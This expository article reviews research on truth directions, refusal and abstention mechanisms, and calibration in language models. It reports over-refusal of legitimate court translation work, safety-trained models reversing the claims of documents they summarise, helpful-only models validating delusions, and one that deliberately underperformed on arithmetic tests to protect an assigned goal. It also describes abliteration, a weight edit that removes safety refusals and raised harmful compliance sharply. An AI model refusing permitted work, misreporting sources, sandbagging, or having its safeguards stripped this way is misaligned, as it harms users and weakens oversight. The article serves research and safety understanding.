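Pretraining never labels a statement as true, so it is not obvious why a base model should have a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one explanation. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that names Sydney as Australia's capital is more likely than most to get New Zealand's wrong too. A model that tracks whether the text so far has been reliable can predict the rest better, which lowers its pretraining loss.

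Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this pattern. The model memorized individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it began to separate true statements from false ones along a line, which lowered its loss further. The researchers also found supporting evidence in pretrained language models, but the experiment shows only that a truth direction can form this way. If it does form this way in pretrained models, it comes from the training objective together with a property of the data, and it should exist before post-training begins.

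### What carries over from the base model

Du and colleagues tested this by comparing stored knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence in base models and their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

To find where a model stores a fact, they ran it three times. One run used a true statement, such as the one about Paris, and they saved all the activations. Another used a false statement of the same form, "The city of Seattle is in France". They then repeated the false statement but replaced a single activation with its counterpart from the true one. If the swap pushed the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the activation at that layer and token helped to supply the fact.

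Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map. In the Llama family, the maps of the base and post-trained models had a correlation of at least 0.979 on all seven sets of statements. The measure is coarse, because it sets everything in the lower half of the range to zero, and single positions still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the maps were similar overall, including for statements taken from the fine-tuning data. Du and colleagues also swapped activations between the models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but swaps in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to keep the base model's representations of facts and add new ones.

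The truth direction also carried over from the base model to the post-trained one. The table compares two probes on the fully post-trained Llama, one built from that model's own activations and one from the base model's. For each set of statements, the probes were trained only on the other five sets. In the steering columns, 1 would mean that adding or subtracting the direction completely switched the model's label between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

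| Statements about | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering, own direction | Steering, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 95% | 96% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95% | 99% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 89% | 92% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 99% | 96% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Assorted facts | 82% | 81% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

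The base model's direction works as well as the post-trained model's own, but what it represents is less certain. Du and colleagues prompted the model for a label and read the activation just before the model wrote it. On simple facts, the truth of a statement and the label the model is about to write nearly always agree, so the direction could represent "about to write TRUE" instead of truth. The steering results fit either reading because they measure the label.

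Ying and colleagues found that post-training does change how models represent sycophantic lies. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 in the post-trained 70B model and 0.59 in the post-trained 8B model. Post-training seems to preserve how the models represent ordinary facts while making their representation of sycophantic lies less like that of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. It could also be a by-product of the same training, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

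Refusal is the clearest case of something that post-training creates. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way as the truth direction, using the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had very little in common with those of the post-trained models. They then added each direction to the fully post-trained Llama's activations while it processed harmless requests. The model refused all of the requests when they added its own direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's. It refused 98% with a direction from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, which a different developer had made from the same base model. So two separate rounds of post-training produced nearly interchangeable directions, at least in this test.

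The base model's refusal direction caused the Tülu model to refuse 85% of harmless requests, which doesn't fit the failure to transfer that Du and colleagues describe. It had almost no effect on how either post-trained model responded to harmful requests. The base model refuses only about a fifth of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly separate dangerous topics from ordinary ones, a distinction that a model trained to refuse could still react to.

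Du and colleagues compared entropy neurons in base and post-trained models. These units in the last layer affect confidence by scaling all the token scores up or down together without changing their order, much as temperature does. If post-training made models overconfident by altering these neurons, they should differ between the two versions, but both versions had largely the same entropy neurons with very similar weights. That rules out one simple explanation for the loss of calibration. However, the study compared the neurons' weights and not how strongly they activate, so the same neurons might still behave differently after post-training. How overconfidence arises inside the network remains unknown.

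### Familiar names and a default "can't answer"

A model needs some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar in order to decline questions about people it doesn't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in the base version of Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

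For all four kinds of name, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the best known-name feature, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the best unknown-name feature. These features reflect what this model can recall, so they are a narrow form of self-knowledge.

Ferrando and colleagues then strengthened the same features in the chat version of Gemma 2. With the unknown-name feature turned up, the smaller chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also one about a famous player. With the known-name feature turned up, it invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The features came from the base model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The intervention was also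 large, with added vectors about twice as long as the activations they changed.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a fuller account for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining is the default:

1. When the text has the form of a chat, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active, whatever the question. They push the reply towards an apology.
2. A familiar name activates "known answer" features.
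3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.
4. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place, and the model declines.

The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess. The same model guesses freely without the chat format. It continued the bare words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. Pretraining rewards such guesses, and post-training made declining the assistant's default.

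A model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal but the model doesn't know the fact in question. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and, when asked for one of his papers, named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active on his name. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer.

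Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. The interventions also needed strengths well above the features' natural levels. In one of them, turning up the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, although under the simple account it should have been.

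### Errors that look like knowledge

The mechanism responds to familiarity, which is a poor predictor of mistakes about famous people. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together, so a model may answer "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination because the model draws on something it learned about the person. An unassociated hallucination, such as an invented birthplace for an unfamiliar person, isn't based on anything the model learned about them.

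To tell the kinds of error apart, they blocked attention from the tokens of the name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the answer changed. They counted a wrong answer as associated if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average. They then tested how well various signals separate each kind of error from right answers. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B, which answered about 29% of the 12,293 questions correctly.

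| Kind of error | Share of all questions | AUROC, probe on last token | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated | 11% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Unassociated | 60% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

A probe detects unassociated errors very well but associated errors only a little better than chance. Token probability detects associated errors no better than chance. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

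Associated errors are a minority, but they are concentrated in subjects people are likely to ask about. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, they made up 14% of answers and about three in ten errors. For the least popular subjects, they made up 1% of answers.

The same difficulty limits refusal training. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had got right. It then declined 82% of new questions of the first kind. It also declined 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training had not taught it to tell these two groups apart. When they trained it to decline questions that had produced associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

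Some of the overlap comes from how the researchers defined the categories. As they point out, they selected errors that depend heavily on the name, so attention to the name should look the same as it does for right answers. Blocking the name probably also affects a confident answer more than a hesitant one, so this selection would make associated errors look confident. The training result is harder to attribute to selection. An AUROC of 0.69 is still above chance, so some information about truth remains.

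This finding is consistent with the success of truth probes on simple facts. Du and colleagues tested statements that the models mostly had right. For these statements, what a model has learned is nearly the same as what is true, so a probe that detects what the model has learned will appear to detect truth. If a model has wrongly learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a truth probe may well label that statement true. Such a probe could detect what Evans and colleagues call dishonesty, but not what they call delusion.

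It also casts doubt on the idea that hallucination has a single internal signature. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had claimed something close to that in *H-Neurons*. They trained a classifier to separate right from wrong answers to trivia questions, using as few individual feed-forward neurons as possible from six models. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough for 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. The neurons also predicted errors in the base models, so Gao and colleagues trace them to pretraining. Making these neurons more active made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text and give up a right answer when a user objected. The researchers therefore interpret the neurons as a tendency to go along with what the user seems to want.

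*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found that they mostly do not. Across six fields and five small open models, classifiers built on these neurons had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the field they came from and 0.563 in others. Gao and colleagues had reported good results on biomedical questions, but those are still short factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi's fields included moral reasoning and weaknesses in computer code, where errors are of a different kind. Even in Gao and colleagues' own tests, the hallucination neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reached 43% on questions about invented things, lower than the random neurons.

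### Do abstention and safety refusal share a mechanism?

Abstention seems to build on a signal from pretraining, while the refusal direction largely appears with post-training, which would suggest two mechanisms. But abstentions and refusals are worded similarly, and post-training may have taught the model one way of declining that different signals can trigger.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and form within each set. For example, one prompt might ask "How can I find the phone number for ...?" about a person who doesn't exist, so the model should abstain. Another might ask about a real private individual, so the model should refuse in order to protect that person. Each has a control that changes as little as possible and that the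 model should answer, such as a request for a public library's number. The dataset includes only sets on which all six tested models behaved as intended. These were a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 7 to 9 billion weights, and a version of each with extra training in abstention and then in safety refusal.

For each kind of declining, they averaged the difference in activations between the prompts and their controls. They then measured the cosine between the two resulting directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space this large would have a cosine near 0. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

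Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along their common midline. This follows from the cosine between the directions, so it isn't further evidence. If two directions have a cosine of 0.75, each has a cosine of √((1 + 0.75)/2), or about 0.94, with the line halfway between them.

Son and colleagues trained one probe to separate abstention prompts from their controls and another to separate safety refusals from theirs, then tested both probes on both kinds of prompt. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, where guessing would give 0.5.

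| Probe trained on | Accuracy on abstention | Accuracy on safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusal | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

The safety probe works about as well on abstention prompts as on safety prompts, but the abstention probe is excellent on abstention prompts and nearly useless on safety prompts. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusal relies mostly on a shared component, while abstention relies more on a separate assessment of whether the question has an answer. A simpler possibility is that the abstention probe detects unfamiliar names, since many abstention prompts contain an invented name and models have features for unfamiliar ones. A probe could reach 95% using those features alone, but they wouldn't help with a request about a real person.

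The two kinds of refusal separate most sharply in the last layers. Son and colleagues translated the final-layer directions into the words they make more likely. The shared direction favours "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two kinds' directions favours words such as "presently" on the abstention side, and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. They call the process "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to declining and then specifies the grounds. That order is open to doubt, because the probes' lopsided results already appeared in early layers, so some information about the grounds must be present well before the model puts them into words.

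Two studies from November 2026 found less overlap. Lim and colleagues built their abstention direction from three sources: questions whose answer is missing from a given text, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. The directions from these sources had cosines of only 0.24 to 0.57 with each other, so abstention itself is not uniform. Their common component had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.68 with the safety refusal direction, depending on the model.

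Lim and colleagues also steered models towards each direction on questions they would normally answer. One question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person when steered towards abstention, and that it couldn't provide information on that when steered towards safety refusal. Among valid replies, 87% to 96% of those under the abstention direction gave reasons to do with knowledge, and at least 96% of those under the refusal direction gave reasons to do with safety. Each direction therefore affects the reason a model gives for declining, as well as whether it declines.

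*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. Each prompt differed from its control only in the words that gave the reason to decline. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.19. The directions for ambiguity and harmful requests were even less similar, at 0.09.

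| Study | Abstention prompts | Cosine with safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Unanswerable requests on the same topics as the harmful ones | 0.70–0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Missing evidence, unsolvable problems, false premises | 0.25–0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Trivia questions about invented things | 0.19 |

The choice of layer explains some of the gap. Son and colleagues report the result from the layer with the closest agreement, while Itai and colleagues compare directions from two different layers, each the most effective for its purpose. The topics may matter more. Son and colleagues' abstention prompts cover areas such as personal data, cybersecurity abuse and forged documents. A model asked for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist might decline partly for privacy reasons, and the "abstention" direction would then contain some safety refusal. A trivia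 question about an invented novel doesn't raise privacy concerns. Matching prompts carefully with their controls can't explain the gap, because the studies with the highest and lowest figures both did it.

The real overlap is therefore probably above zero but smaller than 0.7, at least in open models with up to 12 billion weights, the largest in these studies. The two behaviours can still be linked even if the cosine is small. Both November studies found that changing how readily a model abstains can also change how readily it declines harmful requests.

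## Does removing refusals improve calibration?

Replacing a refusal with an answer doesn't make a model's other answers better calibrated, because a refusal has no confidence attached to it. Many people suspect that guardrails make chatbots evasive, both about what they know and about how sure they are. A guardrail here is any training or rule that leads a model to decline a request or soften its answer because of possible harm. The suspicion is partly right about what models know, because needless refusals withhold true answers and safety training can lead a model to misreport a text it has just read.

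### What guardrails cost

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court gives its staff small language models, run on the court's own computers, for drafting translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual offences in detail, and some models refuse to process them. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) took 100 passages from the court's public rulings, put each into four languages, and asked five open models to translate or summarize them.

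| Model | Refused to summarize / translate | Added a warning to summary / translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% / 7.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% / 6.4% | 3.7% / 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% / 0.2% | 10.5% / 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% / 0.2% | 8.2% / 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

These refusals protect nobody, since the clerk already has the ruling and has to work on it. The rates aren't typical of the court's everyday work, because the researchers picked the most severe 100 of 648 candidate passages. Chance also plays a part, since more requests drew a refusal or a warning in only one of three attempts than in all three.

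A model can also withhold details without refusing. When Wuhrmann and colleagues altered Llama so that it stopped refusing, the share of its summaries that left out or softened explicit details fell from 12.3% to 3.7%. The measure is weak because it relies on one judge model, judge models often gave conflicting ratings of this property, and the two versions of Llama wrote summaries of different lengths. But the researchers also read some of the summaries and found that the original model sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence.

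*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) looked for this kind of loss in everyday questions. It compared four large open models with versions that no longer refuse, using harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. GPT-5-mini judged which reply was more helpful. On the hardest set of requests, the original models lost mainly because they refused. On two easier sets, refusals explained only a small part of the loss. Where both versions answered, another judge model attributed the difference mostly to how usable and complete the information was, followed by correctness and clarity.

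Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses depth and factual precision. The evidence is weaker for precision than for depth, because nobody checked the facts in each reply. The judge only chose a label for why one reply seemed better.

Safety training can also make a model say something false about a document. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their central claim, and had models summarize them. For example, one document might conclude that a vaccine is safe and the other that it is dangerous. A model can summarize the second document faithfully without endorsing it, since "the report concludes that the vaccine is dangerous" is a true statement about the report. All the post-trained models summarized documents they agreed with more faithfully than those they disagreed with, by 4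 to 32 percentage points, with the largest gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some summaries even reported the opposite of the source, with no sign that anything had changed. For Tülu 3 70B, the share of safety-related documents it disagreed with and reversed in this way rose from 6% after imitation training to 47% after preference training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 1% of such documents but declined to summarize 47% of them. The reversals seem to occur only when the source looks authoritative. Zahraei and colleagues tested models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation and found only 2 reversals in 4,592 responses, although models often softened the claims.

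Good evidence supports the complaint about evasive models. The models in these experiments could have given the clerk a translation or the reader an accurate summary, but their training prevented it.

### Filling in twenty missing answers

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It answers 80 of them with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 of those (75%) right, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.15. It declines the other 20. Now suppose someone alters the model so that it answers everything, and assume for now that the first 80 answers stay the same. The effect on calibration depends on why the model had declined the other 20.

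If the 20 were safety refusals, the model may know those answers as well as it knows the rest. In that case it would get 15 of them right, with a confidence of 0.9. That makes 75 right out of 100, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is still 0.15.

If the 20 were abstentions, the model lacked the knowledge. It gets 4 right, and if it states them at 0.9 like everything else, it has 64 right out of 100 and a gap of 0.26. If it gives those answers a confidence of 0.2 instead, they are perfectly calibrated as a group, and

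ECE = 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12

| The 20 questions | Right | Wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 60 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Safety refusals, answered at 0.9 | 75 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Abstentions, answered at 0.9 | 64 | 36 | 0.26 | 0.298 | 0.50 |
| Abstentions, answered at 0.2 | 64 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.200 | 0.69 |

Removing refusals improves all three calibration and discrimination scores in the last row, but it doesn't improve any of the first 80 answers. A user who reads one of those still sees 90% confidence and still has a 75% chance of a right answer. The user also gets 16 more false statements, though with low confidence attached. The model could assign 0.2 to the new answers only because it already had information about which questions it was likely to get wrong, and it had been using that information to decline them.

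Answering former safety refusals can lower ECE in one other way. If the model gives the new answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets a share a of them right, then

ECE = 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × (0.9 − a)

This is below 0.15 only when a is above 0.75, so the model has to do better on the questions it used to refuse than on the others. That could easily happen if it had been refusing simple chemistry questions because they mention explosives. If it got all 20 right, ECE would be 0.10. But the test would then contain more easy questions, and the first 80 answers would be just as overconfident as before.

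Tests of commercial models by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found no sign that models that refuse less are better calibrated. Anthropic's models and Gemini 3 models almost never refused, yet this group had both the best and the worst Brier scores. Claude Opus 4.6 stated probabilities across the whole range and was clearly more confident when it was right. Nearly all of the probabilities Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%.

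*RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the text they are given is inadequate. Wrongly declining and wrongly answering had a correlation of −0.78, so less of one error usually meant more of the other. The models were also poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.41 and 0.58. Over 73% of predictions had the maximum confidence, although accuracy was only 40% to 69%. A model that declined less would avoid some needless refusals, but there is no reason to expect it to stop reporting maximum confidence.

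A model can even become more truthful by declining to answer more often. This is the main reason Grok 4.20 gave far fewer wrong answers than Grok 4.

### Whether abstention survives

The example treats safety refusals and abstentions as separate. But a change aimed at safety refusals might also affect abstention, since the two partly share an internal direction in some models. Experiments on this have had conflicting results.

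In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan suppressed safety refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and checked whether the model still said "I don't know" when it should. Safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%. Abstentions went from 82% to 88%, a difference that chance could explain. This result supports the case for fewer guardrails, because it suggests that a model can lose most of its safety refusals and still admit ignorance.

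Itai and colleagues got a contrary result in Qwen3-4B. They asked the model who plays a made-up character in a film. It reasoned that it didn't recall the name and gave no answer. When they suppressed safety refusal, it named an actress who doesn't exist either. That is a single example, but suppressing safety refusal also made the model abstain less often on other questions about invented things.

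In Itai and colleagues' experiment, changing safety refusals affected both other kinds of declining, but changing how readily the model declined ambiguous questions had no effect on safety refusals. Both studies used small models, so it is hard to say what would happen in a large one. A developer who wants to reduce refusals would have to measure abstention separately, because the total number of declined requests could fall whether or not abstention changed.

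### More popular falsehoods

The example also assumed that the first 80 answers stay the same, which seems nearly true for most kinds of question. Editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing is often called abliteration, and its defenders describe it as a clean change. Wuhrmann and colleagues ran standard tests on Llama 3.3 70B before and after such an edit.

| Test | Before | Change |
|---|---|---|
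| MMLU, exam questions | 81.3 | −0.7 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 87.9 | −0.2 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 92.0 | +0.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.5 | −7.1 |
| XSTest, refusals of harmless requests | 3.6 | −3.6 |
| HarmBench, compliance with harmful requests | 14.5 | +41.0 |

The model kept its knowledge and its ability to follow instructions, but did clearly worse on questions where the popular answer is false. This result comes from one model, and multiple-choice forms of TruthfulQA contain cues that distort scores, but the drop has appeared repeatedly. Arditi and colleagues, whose 2024 paper many of these experiments build on, found losses of 1.0 to 3.5 points in 13 models.

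*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reports an experiment on whether the loss occurs because the model has lost the correct information or because it has become more likely to say something else. The post is a weak source because the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with the help of a language model. The experiment is still worth knowing about because it addresses the distinction that matters here.

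The experiment paired one true answer with one false answer for each TruthfulQA question, which avoids some of the cues. A Qwen model preferred the true answer on 49.9% of questions before the edit to remove refusals and on 46.3% afterwards. A truth probe on the model's activations was right 87.3% of the time before the edit and 86.7% afterwards. If the probe detects truth, the activations still distinguished true statements from false ones after the edit.

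The effect was larger when models wrote their own answers to the 790 questions.

| Model | Answers with a falsehood, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma | 31.5% | 30.8% |

For example, the original Qwen answered that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the edited version confidently named one. Much of the increase came from invented details like this, added to otherwise correct answers. The judge model agreed only moderately with human labels, but the same model marked both versions.

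Gemma showed no clear rise in falsehoods after its refusals were removed, so removing refusals doesn't automatically cause one. Too few models were tested to tell why Gemma differs. Its result is also uncertain, because another group found that Gemma lost 8.3 points on a multiple-choice version of the test.

One possible reason a model repeats more myths when it refuses less is that many TruthfulQA questions take a myth for granted, so a true answer has to contradict the person asking. A more compliant model might accept the premise as well as the request. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that strengthening certain neurons made models accept false premises, but the post's test of this explanation was inconclusive.

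The post doesn't report calibration, but it does report that the entropy of the text, a measure of how spread out the token probabilities are, stayed within a few percent of the original. If a model is wrong more often but its probabilities are as concentrated as before, it has probably become more overconfident. However, this inference relies on averages over whole replies, and most tokens in a reply have nothing to do with whether it is true.

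### Stated confidence when there is nothing to refuse

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested the same kind of edit on a task that no model refused, so any change is a side effect. A Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model, each in its original and edited form, read identical notes on 60 Warsaw stocks and bet on whether each price would rise or fall in the coming week. Each of the four versions bet five times per stock per week for 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

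| After the edit | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

After the edit, Gemma's stated confidence fell very slightly, while Qwen's rose by almost 11 points. These opposite changes are hard to explain if refusal training had been holding back each model's real assessment. Both edited models also used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain" when asked to criticize their own decision, so a reader who judged Gemma's confidence by its tone would have wrongly concluded that it had risen.

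The task can't show whether confidence tracked skill better or worse afterward, because no version had any skill at predicting the market. If Qwen was right about half the time both before and after, it became more overconfident. But Fafuła doesn't report calibration, and in a mostly rising market, betting on a rise more often could have changed the model's accuracy.

The study has one author and covers a single task in Polish, and both edited models came from one supplier. Fafuła had predicted that the edited models would state low confidence less often, but the data didn't confirm this, since almost no decision in any version had a confidence of 0.45 or below. He settled on the list of doubt words only after the run. An earlier pilot had found that the edit removed all doubt, but it compared two versions compressed with different software, and the result partly reversed once he compared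 clean copies. Other studies of altered models may contain similar errors if nobody has checked for them.

None of the studies of altered models described here includes a simple before-and-after comparison on factual questions. To make one, a researcher would compute ECE and AUROC for each version of the model on the questions that both versions answer, and report the newly answered questions separately.

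### Models trained never to refuse

Developers can also train a model to comply with every request, making it "helpful-only". Such models have legitimate uses, such as testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, which is hard to test if the model refuses to try. Sosis, Roger and Khursheed (2026) studied what else changes when a model learns never to refuse. They tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, along with two altered Qwen models.

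Most of these models validated users' delusions, an extreme form of sycophancy. They also lacked a coherent character. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often complied with a harmful request and then, when asked about it, expressed regret and called its own answer inappropriate. It still refused fairly often. Most of the models ignored an operator's instruction to refuse harmful requests, although they could follow other instructions.

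In one experiment on honesty, models received simple arithmetic problems along with information that a high score would interfere with a goal they had been assigned. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed to protect the goal much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5, which often recognized the situation as a test and rejected it.

Topics the Chinese government treats as sensitive offer a fairly direct test of the idea that each refusal hides a true answer. Qwen's developers trained it to avoid these topics. The researchers compared the original Qwen3.5 with an edited version that doesn't refuse. The table separates refusals from answers that take the government's side.

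| Qwen3.5 35B | Refused | Took the government's side | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasoning | 21% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| Edited, with reasoning | 0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Original, without reasoning | 20% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Edited, without reasoning | 0% | 91.5% | 8.5% |

After the edit, the model stopped refusing and mostly gave the official view instead. Without reasoning, answers other than the official view rose from 0.5% to 8.5%. With reasoning, there were fewer of them than before the edit. A model learns what to say as well as when to decline, and removing the refusals doesn't remove what it learned to say.

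Sosis, Roger and Khursheed also trained their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Training the models simply to comply produced many of the same faults, including sycophancy and regret. They saw no serious misbehaviour after fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless material, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. One result favoured removing refusals. The retrained Qwen models became less censored on sensitive Chinese topics, even when asked in Chinese, although all the training was in English. So retraining may bring out answers that editing the weights directly doesn't.

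Most of the faults were avoidable. The researchers wrote a description of a consistent helpful-only character and trained models on questions about it. They also trained one version on invented documents describing the character. Both kinds of model misbehaved less, expressed less regret and followed operators' instructions to refuse. The Qwen versions also became less censored.

Sycophancy was harder to fix. The models still often validated delusions despite training meant to stop this, so removing refusals evidently doesn't teach a model to disagree. The version that learned from documents also deliberately underperformed more often than before. These tests measure character and behaviour rather than calibration, but a model that agrees with a deluded user will be wrong about how likely the user is to be right.

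### Fixing needless refusals without removing the rest

Many of the problems guardrails cause can be fixed with narrower changes than removing refusals. In the court study, adding a single sentence telling Llama that it was an assistant at the court halved its refusals, with no change to the weights. This was tested on a subset of 500 requests, and Wuhrmann and colleagues say a larger analysis is needed.

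Zahraei and colleagues compared a broad and a narrow remedy for unfaithful summaries. First they post-trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without the safety examples in its training data. Leaving out these examples made summaries on safety topics 7.5 points more faithful after preference training. The overall gap between agreeable and disagreeable documents fell only slightly, from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because the model became slightly less faithful to documents about facts and mathematics. Without the safety examples, the model's average score also fell from 80.1 to 48.4 on safety tests and from 64.3 to 59.1 on capability tests.

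Another run used preference data in which a faithful summary of a disagreeable document counted as the better response. This cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. It improved accurate reporting far more than removing the model's safety training did.

Telling models to be faithful had less predictable effects. It helped most of the 15 models but made 5 worse. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often summarized a false claim accurately and then added a separate note of disagreement, which Zahraei and colleagues count as faithful. The instruction ruled out such notes, and the model's faithfulness on socially sensitive topics fell by 26 points.

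Removing refusals still makes sense in some settings. Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend an edited model for criminal-law work at the court, where the requests are legitimate and only staff have access. A translation takes its facts from the ruling, so a greater tendency to repeat popular myths matters less there than in a chatbot that answers medical questions. People could also send harmful requests to a public chatbot, and the edited Llama complied with 55.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

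## Which training methods do improve calibration?

Several methods lower the calibration error of post-trained models without changing when they refuse. Some only change how a program interprets the model's scores, while others retrain the network. The methods that need little compute mostly correct average confidence. Making a model less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones takes more training, and the gains shrink on unfamiliar questions.

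### Dividing the scores by a constant

Temperature scaling keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the temperature, the constant τ that divides the scores before softmax. A developer collects questions with known answers and picks the τ that gives the lowest log loss on the correct options. An overconfident model needs a τ above 1. The developer can apply this τ just when computing confidence and keep sampling answers as before. The table shows how a τ of 2 changes the probabilities for two invented questions with four options each.

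| Scores of the four options | Probabilities at τ = 1 | Probabilities at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, −5, −5 | 73%, 27%, 0%, 0% | 61%, 37%, 1%, 1% |
| 4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 80%, 7%, 7%, 7% | 54%, 15%, 15%, 15% |

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps the options within each question in the same order, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. But it can change how the questions rank by confidence. Before the correction, the model was more confident on the second question. Afterwards it is more confident on the first, because the second question's three weak alternatives together gain more probability from a high temperature than the first question's one strong alternative. Temperature scaling therefore corrects calibration, but it can also move AUROC slightly in either direction.

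The gain often disappears when the questions differ from the data used to fit τ. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted τ once on similar questions and once on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and replies. The table gives the ECE for each fit.

| Model | No correction | τ from similar questions | τ from Alpaca |
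|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
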